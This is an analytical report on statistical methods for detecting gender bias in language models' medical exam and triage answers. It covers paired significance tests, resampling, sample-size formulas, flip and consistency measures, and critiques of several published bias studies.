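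GPT-4o answered four more neutral questions correctly than male ones. With 10 flips, 7 favour neutral and 3 favour male. Ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 34% of the time, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

GPT-4o's largest gap, four questions, is not significant however many answers flipped. A gap of four requires at least four flips, all in the same direction, and four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5% of the time. Any additional flips must cancel out, which only weakens the evidence. When all the flips go in one direction, the p-value is 6.3% for five flips and 3.1% for six. A gap in this test therefore has to reach at least six questions, or 3 points, to be significant, and none of the three models has a gap that large.

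With many flips, a formula can replace the coin calculation. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, uses the version

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction. A value above 3.84 is significant. The split of 7 and 3 gives 0.9. Subtracting 1 makes the formula more cautious, and near the threshold this can matter. Kotawala found a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions that was significant by the formula without the subtraction (p = 0.049) but not by the exact calculation (p = 0.054).

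Separate error bars on each accuracy can't replace the paired test, because they can overlap even when the paired test gives a low p-value. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) compares Gemini and Grok on 546 items, and their error bars overlap. Only Gemini was right on 17 items and only Grok on 6, which gives a p-value of 3.5% in the paired test. But this was one of four comparisons, and adjusting for that raised the p-value to 10%.

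### Cochran's Q for three variants

Comparing three gender variants in pairs takes three tests, and each can produce a significant result by chance. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs without adjusting for the number of tests found at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. The paper recommends a single overall test first, then adjusted tests of the pairs only if the overall result is significant. The same advice applies to gender variants.

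Cochran's Q is an overall test for right-or-wrong answers. It gives the same result as the Friedman test, which Mandujano Reyes uses. For three variants it simplifies to

Q = (sum of the squared gaps between pairs, in questions) / m

where m is the number of questions that the model did not answer equally well in all three variants. The top line measures the same spread as the standard deviation, and m allows for how much of it the flips could produce by chance.

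GPT-4o's gaps are 1, 3 and 4 questions, and their squares add up to 26. If 10 answers flip between each pair of variants, there are 30 flips in total. Each question that flips does so in two of the three pairs, so m is 15 and Q is 26/15 = 1.73. Chance alone would produce a Q at least that high about 42% of the time. The smallest m that could produce these scores is 4, and an exact calculation then puts the probability at 7%. The overall test is therefore not significant either, whatever the number of flips.

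Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on real data from 1,497 questions in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering 14 subjects. The overall difference among the models was clearly significant. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before adjustment, but only three did afterwards.

### When one case appears in many versions

The clinical study compares prompts on 2,200 questions, but these come from only 140 original cases. Treating the questions as independent would make the results look far more precise than they are. If the word "woman" causes a model to answer one case wrongly, it may well do so in all five ethnic versions of that case, and those five errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

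The mathematics test MGSM has 250 problems, each in ten languages, much like one patient described in many versions. Miller found that the standard error of an Anthropic model's accuracy on this test was 0.86 points when he treated all 2,500 questions as independent and 1.62 points when he grouped the versions of each problem. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

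The usual solution is to resample whole cases. To compare women and men in the prompt experiment, a researcher would draw 140 cases at random from the 140, with replacement, and keep every version of each drawn case. Repeating this several thousand times and recording female minus male accuracy each time gives an interval that accounts for the grouping of versions by case. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with paraphrases, resampling whole questions rather than single wordings.

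That method works for a signed difference, which can be zero or negative, but shuffling is better for the range or the CV. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing language models, describes shuffling for a comparison of two models. The test swaps the models' labels at random on each question, recalculates the difference, and counts how often the shuffled result exceeds the real one. For gender variants, the researcher shuffles the labels "male", "female" and "neutral" within each case, moving all the ethnic versions of a variant together. The shuffled ranges and CVs show what chance produces, without assuming a bell curve or guessing about flips. Anyone with the clinical study's individual answers could do this in a few minutes.

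### Mistral on 4,659 exam questions

Ahmed and Sadka ran a much larger test in *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral*. They started with 1,272 MedQA questions and made three altered copies of 1,129 of them, changing the patient's gender in one, ethnicity in another and age in the third. They gave all 4,659 items, including the originals, to Mistral 7B-Instruct, a small open model.

| Version | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap from original | p-value |
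|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 543 of 1,272 | 42.7% | | |
| Gender swapped | 454 of 1,129 | 40.2% | −2.5 points | 0.219 |
| Ethnicity changed | 458 of 1,129 | 40.6% | −2.1 points | 0.293 |
| Age changed | 437 of 1,129 | 38.7% | −4.0 points | 0.048 |

The p-value for age rises to 0.143 after an adjustment for three comparisons. Ahmed and Sadka conclude that the model is demographically neutral.

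The data support a weaker conclusion than the paper draws. By the paper's own calculation, its test can reliably detect a gap of 5.7 points, but such a test would miss a real gap of 3 points about two times in three. The paper argues that because every observed gap is below 5.7 points, the lack of significance reflects real stability and not a shortage of data. This is backwards, because gaps below 5.7 points are the ones the test can't reliably detect.

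The gap must be that large to be detected because the paper's p-values come from tests that treat the original and altered questions as unrelated. Its methods also include McNemar's test, which compares the answers to each question before and after the change and would be far more sensitive. If 5% of answers flipped, a paired comparison of 1,129 questions could reliably detect a gap of 1.9 points.

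A paired test would also have required the same questions in the original and gender-swapped sets. The original accuracy includes 143 questions with no altered copy. If Mistral got 89 of those right (62%), its accuracy on the other 1,129 originals was 40.2%, the same as after the gender swap, and there was no gap.

A more serious problem for a study of gender is that the swap turns men into women and women into men, so if the original exam was balanced, the altered set has about as many of each. A model that did 5 points worse on women would lose accuracy on the questions changed from men to women and gain it on those changed from women to men, so its total accuracy would barely change. The comparison can show that editing gender affects the model's answers, but not which sex gets worse ones.

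The paper also contains a second set of figures that cannot describe the same run as the first. A breakdown by difficulty lists 330 original questions as answered correctly, not 543, and only two flips among the 1,129 gender swaps. If the breakdown is right, the swap had almost no effect on Mistral.

### How many cases a one-point gap requires

The number of cases to collect depends on the gap δ that the test should detect and on the flip rate f. Kotawala gives the standard formula for paired right-or-wrong answers, which for a flip rate f becomes

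N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (f − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For a gap of one percentage point, δ is 0.01.

| Share of answers that flip | Cases needed to detect a 1-point gap |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1,600 |
| 5% | 3,900 |
| 15% | 11,800 |
| Separate cases for each gender, accuracy 58% | 38,000 per gender |

These figures are for one comparison, such as women with men. Testing all three pairs of variants with the simplest adjustment, which divides the 5% significance threshold by three, raises the number of questions required from 3,900 to about 5,200. At the same flip rate, a single comparison using the clinical study's 200 cases could reliably detect only gaps of 4.4 points or more. Using all 1,734 JAMA cases, before any exclusions, would lower that minimum only to 1.5 points.

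Software can do this calculation, but many calculators assume that the two sets of scores come from separate questions. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, has a quick formula that makes this assumption and a slower simulation that allows for shared difficulty. The simulation is the right one for gender variants. Kotawala also warns against multiplying the answer from an unpaired calculator by one minus the correlation between the two sets of scores. With three of the five tools he checked, this shortcut gave 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

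Asking each question several times can also help if the model's answers vary between runs. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats help less and less because they remove only the randomness in the answers, not the effect of chance on which cases are in the test.

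## What equal accuracy can hide

Suppose a model answers the male and female variants of 200 questions with these results:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right in both variants | 100 |
| Right only in the male variant | 20 |
| Right only in the female variant | 20 |
| Wrong in both variants | 60 |

The model answers 120 of the 200 questions correctly for men and 120 for women, an accuracy of 60% for each. The accuracy range and the CV are both zero, and they would stay at zero if a neutral variant also had 60% accuracy. But on 40 questions, the model was right for one sex and wrong for the other. McNemar's test would not detect this either, because 20 of these questions favor each sex. Another model could get the same 120 questions right for both sexes, and none of these measures would distinguish it from the first.

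### Counting the questions that change

The flip rate is the share of questions that a model gets right in one variant and wrong in another. If b questions are right only for men and c only for women, out of N, then

accuracy gap = |b − c| / N

flip rate = (b + c) / N

In the example, the gap is 0 and the flip rate is 20%. The gap can never exceed the flip rate, so a large gap always means many flips, but there can also be many flips when the gap is small.

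A related measure is the share of questions the model answers correctly in every variant, which is 50% in the example. With two variants, this share equals the mean accuracy minus half the flip rate (60% − 10% = 50%).

The share of questions answered the same way in every variant depends on which option the model chose, whether or not it was correct. Suppose that on 15 of the 60 questions it got wrong for both sexes, the model chose one wrong option for the man and another for the woman. It then gave the same answer on 145 of the 200 questions (72.5%) and changed its answer on the other 55 (27.5%). Many papers call the share of changed answers the flip rate too, including *EQUITRIAGE* and work by Yang and colleagues. This report calls it the answer-change rate.

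Both rates depend on accuracy. A question whose answer changes must be wrong in at least one version, so with K versions and a mean accuracy of A, the share of questions that change can't exceed K(1 − A). For three gender variants the cap is 15% at an accuracy of 95%, and at 58% there is effectively no cap. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of models that favour particular options, uses this cap to rescale its rates. It also found correlations of −0.89 to −0.98 between answer changes and accuracy, even when the accuracy came from separate questions or orderings. A more accurate model will therefore usually look more stable, and it also tends to have a lower CV.

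### Right in every version

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, turned two of these shares into named measures for medical questions:

ReAcc = share of questions where ô_p = o\* for every version p

ReCon = share of questions where ô_p = ô_q for every pair of versions p and q

Here ô_p is the option the model chooses in version p, and o\* is the correct one. Each question has seven versions. One is the standard format. Another has no options, so a second model matches the free answer to an option. The other five move the correct answer to position D, remove the option letters, replace the letters with Roman numerals, ask for the three wrong options, or replace the correct option with "None of the provided options".

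| Model | Mean accuracy over the versions | ReAcc | ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| MedGemma 4B | 52.1% | 3.3% | 6.2% |

One version accounts for much of these drops. GPT-5-mini scores between 80.8% and 90.6% on six of the versions and 64.1% on the one where "None of the provided options" is correct. ReAcc can't exceed the lowest of the seven accuracies, so GPT-5-mini's 58.0% is close to the 64.1% limit. None of the versions changes the patient's gender, which would be a much milder edit because it only swaps a few words. But the same formulas work for gender variants. In the opening example, ReAcc is 50% and ReCon is 72.5%.

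ReCon needs to be read next to ReAcc, because a model that chose the same wrong option every time would have a perfect ReCon.

A less strict approach is to ask for a correct answer in most versions. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2026), in *CAT*, calculate the share of a question's versions that the model gets right, RC, and then define

MCA(c) = share of questions with RC of at least c

With three gender variants, MCA(2/3) is the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least two variants, and MCA(1) is the share it answers correctly in all three. Cavalin and colleagues tested eight small models on MedQA with the options in ten different orders. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B scored 70.3% on the ordinary test but answered only 33.2% of questions correctly in all ten orders. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 56.6% on the ordinary test but answered 39.0% correctly in all ten orders, so which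 model is better depends on how much consistency the user requires.

They also plot MCA against c and summarise the curve in one number, CORE, which is the area under the curve multiplied by the curve's similarity to a flat line at 100%. CORE is a poor measure of consistency because it is close to the mean accuracy squared. A question with an RC of 0.7 counts at every threshold up to 0.7, so it adds 0.7 to the area, and the total area is the mean accuracy over all versions. The similarity comes from an algorithm for comparing shapes, but against a flat line the algorithm only adds up how far the curve falls below it, which again gives roughly the mean accuracy.

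The published figures support this. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B has a mean accuracy of 0.659 over the ten orders. The square of that is 0.434, and the model's CORE is 0.424. For all eight models on MedQA, squared mean accuracy and CORE are within 0.02 of each other. BioMistral and Mistral have the same mean accuracy, 0.338, and BioMistral has a slightly higher CORE, although Mistral is right in all ten orders on 4.9% of questions and BioMistral on only 3.4%. MCA(1) is the part of the framework to use for gender variants.

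### How often gender changes the answer

*EQUITRIAGE* has a case close to the opening example. It gave five models 9,346 pairs of emergency cases that differed in the patient's gender and first name, and asked for one of five levels of urgency. The share of pairs in which the level changed ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. Nemotron's changes nearly cancelled out, because it rated the woman as less urgent in 92 pairs for every 100 in which it rated the man as less urgent. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the figure was 215 per 100. Comparing average ratings would reveal DeepSeek's bias but would mostly miss that Nemotron's rating depends on the patient's gender and name in over two fifths of pairs.

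In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 MedQA questions. Before each question, they added a short description of a patient who was male or female and White, Black or Hispanic, then compared the model's answer with its answer to the original question. Of 5,400 answers, 1,097 (20.3%) changed. The rates for individual models ranged from 16.0% for MedGemma 27B to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM 8B. Every model answered the same number of questions, so the average of these rates should equal the overall 20.3%, but it is 36%.

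Neither figure isolates the effect of gender. The descriptions vary race and sex together, and they often give a fixed age of 45. The original patient also stays in the text, so one altered question introduces a 45-year-old white man and continues with a 25-year-old woman. The models ran at temperature 0.7, so their answers vary even when the question doesn't change. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues recorded ten runs of each question, which could have shown how much the answers vary, but they compared each altered answer with a single baseline answer.

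In the paper's other test, each model had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a particular wrong option correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. In a case of bowel disease, GPT-4o mini changed the 24-year-old man to a woman, then gave the same answer as before. That answer was reasonable, but the model had just chosen gender as the detail that would change it.

*Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* varied the gender of the model's persona instead of the patient's. Six models answered 117 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as a female, a male and an unspecified persona. Depending on the model, the three personas were all right or all wrong in 91.45% to 97.44% of cases, so they differed in 3 to 10 cases. When the models judged whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis, agreement between the personas fell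 as low as 58.97%. The study is a useful comparison because the persona's gender has no bearing on the diagnosis, yet changing it still affected whether the model was right in a few percent of cases. It doesn't measure how a model treats female patients.

Newer models can also give very different advice to men and women. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested three of them with the same symptoms for male and female patients and counted how often they recommended the emergency room. The percentages are consistent with 30 answers per group.

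| Model | Age 25: men / women | Age 38: men / women | Age 65: men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.3% / 0.0% | 33.3% / 0.0% | 90.0% / 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% / 6.7% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.7% / 6.7% | 93.3% / 73.3% | 100% / 100% |

Chance can't plausibly explain a difference of 90 points. The table shows that gender changes the advice, but it doesn't show that the advice to women is wrong, because the cases have no answer key and the same symptoms can point to different illnesses in a young man and a young woman. The result also depends heavily on the choice of cases, since a test with only 65-year-olds would have found no difference.

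### Accuracy matters more, but flips still matter

Arguably, patients need correct answers rather than consistent ones. A model with 85% accuracy for both sexes and a flip rate of 10% is right in both variants on 80% of questions, while a model with 60% accuracy and no flips is right in both on 60%. The second model's greater consistency is no reason to prefer it. In the persona study, Gemma-2-2B gave consistent results in more than 95% of cases but was right in only 48%.

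This is a good argument against ranking models by flip rate alone. But flips can still do harm when accuracy is equal, because equal accuracy may hold only for the test's mix of cases. In the opening example, suppose the 20 questions the model gets right only for men are all among 50 heart cases, and the 20 it gets right only for women are all among 50 skin cases. In a cardiology department, the model would be 40 points more accurate for men, despite its perfect score on both measures in the test. Mistakes about the heart are also likely to do more harm than mistakes about the skin, so the two sets of errors don't compensate for each other.

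Another reply is that some flips are random. This is certainly true, and it is possible to measure how many.

### Asking the same question twice

The way to do it is to run the unchanged question several times and see how often the result changes anyway. For one question, let p_m be the probability that the model is right for a man and p_f the probability that it is right for a woman. If the model answers each variant once, in independent runs, the probability of a flip is

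p_m(1 − p_f) + p_f(1 − p_m)

If it answers the male variant twice, the two results differ with probability 2p_m(1 − p_m), and for the female variant this is 2p_f(1 − p_f). Subtracting the average of these two from the first expression leaves

excess flips = (p_m − p_f)²

If a model is right half the time for both men and women, half of the comparisons between the sexes are flips, but so are half of the repeats, so the excess is zero. If it is right 90% of the time for men and 10% for women, the flip rate is 82% between the sexes and 18% on repeats, an excess of 64 percentage points.

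Averaged over all questions, this excess is zero only if gender changes no question's probability of a correct answer. The accuracy gap averages p_m − p_f, so a question that favours men can cancel one that favours women. The excess averages the squares of these differences, which can't cancel because none is negative. Two runs of each variant are enough to estimate the excess over a large test, and more runs show which questions are responsible. Shuffling the gender labels within each question, as for the range and the CV, shows how large an excess chance alone would produce.

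The same calculation works for any yes/no result, such as whether to send a patient to the emergency room. For 25-year-old patients, a randomly chosen answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 about a man differs from one about a woman 90% of the time, while two answers about the same sex differ 9% of the time.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, repeating unchanged cases altered the urgency level only 0.4% of the time, while changing the patient's gender and name altered it 11.7% of the time for Gemini-3-Flash. When the researchers hid the patient's name, age and gender, Gemini's rate fell to 0.5%, about the same as for repeats. Repeats were less stable in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, where reordering the options changed closed models' answers about as often as asking again in the same order. Reordering clearly added changes only for GPT-6 Luna. Without the repeats, all of the changes after reordering would have looked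 like an effect of the order.

Comparing a gender swap with repeated runs can't separate the effect of gender from the effect of changing a few words. Yang and colleagues re-examined an earlier study of medical triage that altered the patient's gender or the style of writing. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 changed the answers more than repeated runs did, but only two of those 14 changed them more than a neutral rewording did, and neither was a gender edit. On MedQA, a larger model than the one in their main example changed its answer in 7.4% of cases after a gender swap and 6.0% after a rewording, so gender accounts for perhaps 1.4 percentage points.

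A full test therefore needs to measure how often answers change when a question is repeated, when it is reworded and when the gender in it is swapped. The rewording must alter as much text as the swap because, in one of Yang and colleagues' tests, answer changes rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered text rose from 5% to 60%. They also concede that paraphrasing a medical case may shift its meaning slightly, which would raise the rewording rate and hide a small gender effect.

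A flip rate can miss a consistent preference even when it is compared with the right baseline. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether thousands of biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a rewording did. But the model's internal scores shifted systematically away from "professor" when the person became a woman. The shift was about 0.5 on a scale where biographies typically differ by 15 to 20, so it rarely changed the answer. It would matter only in close cases, so a test with few of them would not reveal it.

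### SkewSize and its sign

Benkirane and colleagues also reported a third measure, SkewSize. Albuquerque, Schrouff and colleagues designed it to capture which mistakes a model makes in each group, since accuracy gaps reflect only how many it makes (*Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes*, 2024). For each correct answer, or class, one calculates an effect size: how strongly the model's predictions depend on the group, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). In the treat/wait example, the effect size is 0.41 for both classes, even though accuracy was equal.

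SkewSize then combines the classes by taking the skewness of their effect sizes:

SkewSize = average of (v − v̄)³ / s³

where v is the effect size in a class, v̄ the mean effect size and s their population standard deviation. Three invented sets of four classes show how it behaves:

| Effect sizes | SkewSize |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | +1.15 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −1.15 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0 |

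SkewSize is positive when the group matters a lot in a few classes and little in the rest, and negative when it matters a lot in most classes. The sign doesn't show which sex gets worse answers, because the effect sizes have no direction. A value of zero doesn't mean there is no bias, as the third row shows. SkewSize can't be calculated in the treat/wait example, because the two effect sizes are equal and their standard deviation is therefore zero.

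Benkirane and colleagues still treat zero as the best value. They report that fine-tuning moved the gender SkewSize from −0.25 to −0.02 and the ethnicity SkewSize from −0.49 to 0.60, and conclude that gender bias fell while ethnic differences grew. The change for ethnicity could equally mean that a widespread effect became limited to a few classes, which would be an improvement. The preprint reports only SkewSize, not the individual effect sizes that would settle this. If the classes were the shuffled option letters, they would have no medical meaning anyway.

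### Explanations that differ by gender

The models in the clinical study also explained their choices, and Benkirane and colleagues found that the explanations differed by gender much more than the accuracies did. They measured this with two scores, GenderBias and BiasScore, which are negative for masculine-leaning text and positive for feminine-leaning text. GenderBias places the whole explanation on a scale derived from 100 pairs of sentences that differ only in gender, while BiasScore adds up the leanings of the individual words. For GPT-4o in the running example, the median BiasScore was −0.56 for men, −0.47 for patients of unstated gender and 0.04 for women, although the accuracies were within 2 points of each other.

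They take such differences as a sign that models with similar accuracy may reason differently. The scores don't support this conclusion, because an explanation about a woman will usually contain "she" and "her". In their reference values, "he is sick" has a BiasScore of −0.14 and "she is sick" has 0.22, though neither sentence contains any reasoning.

The prompts cause a similar problem. With the debiasing and reasoning prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's BiasScore for women rose from 0.71 to 2.60, while its accuracy range fell from 1.40 points to 0.87. But that prompt tells the model to discuss the patient's background and possible biases in the explanation, which probably leads it to use more gendered words. Replacing all gendered words with neutral ones before scoring would be a simple check.

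In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared what the explanations mean instead of how gendered they sound. They made versions of 2,000 medical questions with "he", "she" and "they", and also removed the decisive symptoms one at a time, which gave about 69,000 items. GPT-4.1 answered each item and gave its reasoning. A language program rated how similar the reasoning was between versions, with 1 meaning the same meaning. The average scores were between 0.844 and 0.856, and the least similar 5% of pairs scored below about 0.73 to 0.75.

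For each comparison, Ghosh and colleagues read 200 pairs near that cut-off and sorted the differences into four types: which finding the model treated as decisive, the order of its steps, whether it included or left out a test or treatment, and its tone. A missing test could harm a patient even if the diagnosis is right, whereas a change in tone probably wouldn't. But they don compare these figures with how similar two explanations are when the question hasn't changed. If that similarity is also about 0.85, the pronouns make no difference. The pairs they read are also the ones where random variation would be largest.

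### Without answer options

Answer options may hide differences by limiting what a model can say. To test this, Benkirane and colleagues gave models the cases from their prompt comparison without the options. They then measured how many words the free answers shared with the correct one. All three models they report did best on female patients. GPT-4o's overlap was 30.19% for women, 28.38% for men and 28.24% for patients of unstated gender. They contrast these results with the minor gender differences in the multiple-choice test.

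The contrast appears in the CV but not in the range. GPT-4o's range fell slightly, from 2.03 points with options to 1.95 without them, while its CV rose from 1.66% to 3.8%, mainly because the mean was less than half as high. The direction of the gap changed, since with options GPT-4o had been 0.92 points more accurate for men. Word overlap is also a crude way to mark a diagnosis, because a correct synonym scores nothing and a long answer can match words by accident.

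Benkirane and colleagues also write that, without answer options, all the models' explanations lean masculine for every patient gender. Their plotted values don't support this. For female patients, GenderBias is positive, meaning feminine, for all four models shown, and the extreme negative values that the text attributes to Claude 3.5 Sonnet are Claude 3 Haiku's BiasScores. For both Claude models, GenderBias and BiasScore point in opposite directions on the same explanations. Haiku's GenderBias for female patients is 1.84, while its BiasScore is −5.66. Until someone works out why, neither score is good evidence that answer options hide a bias.
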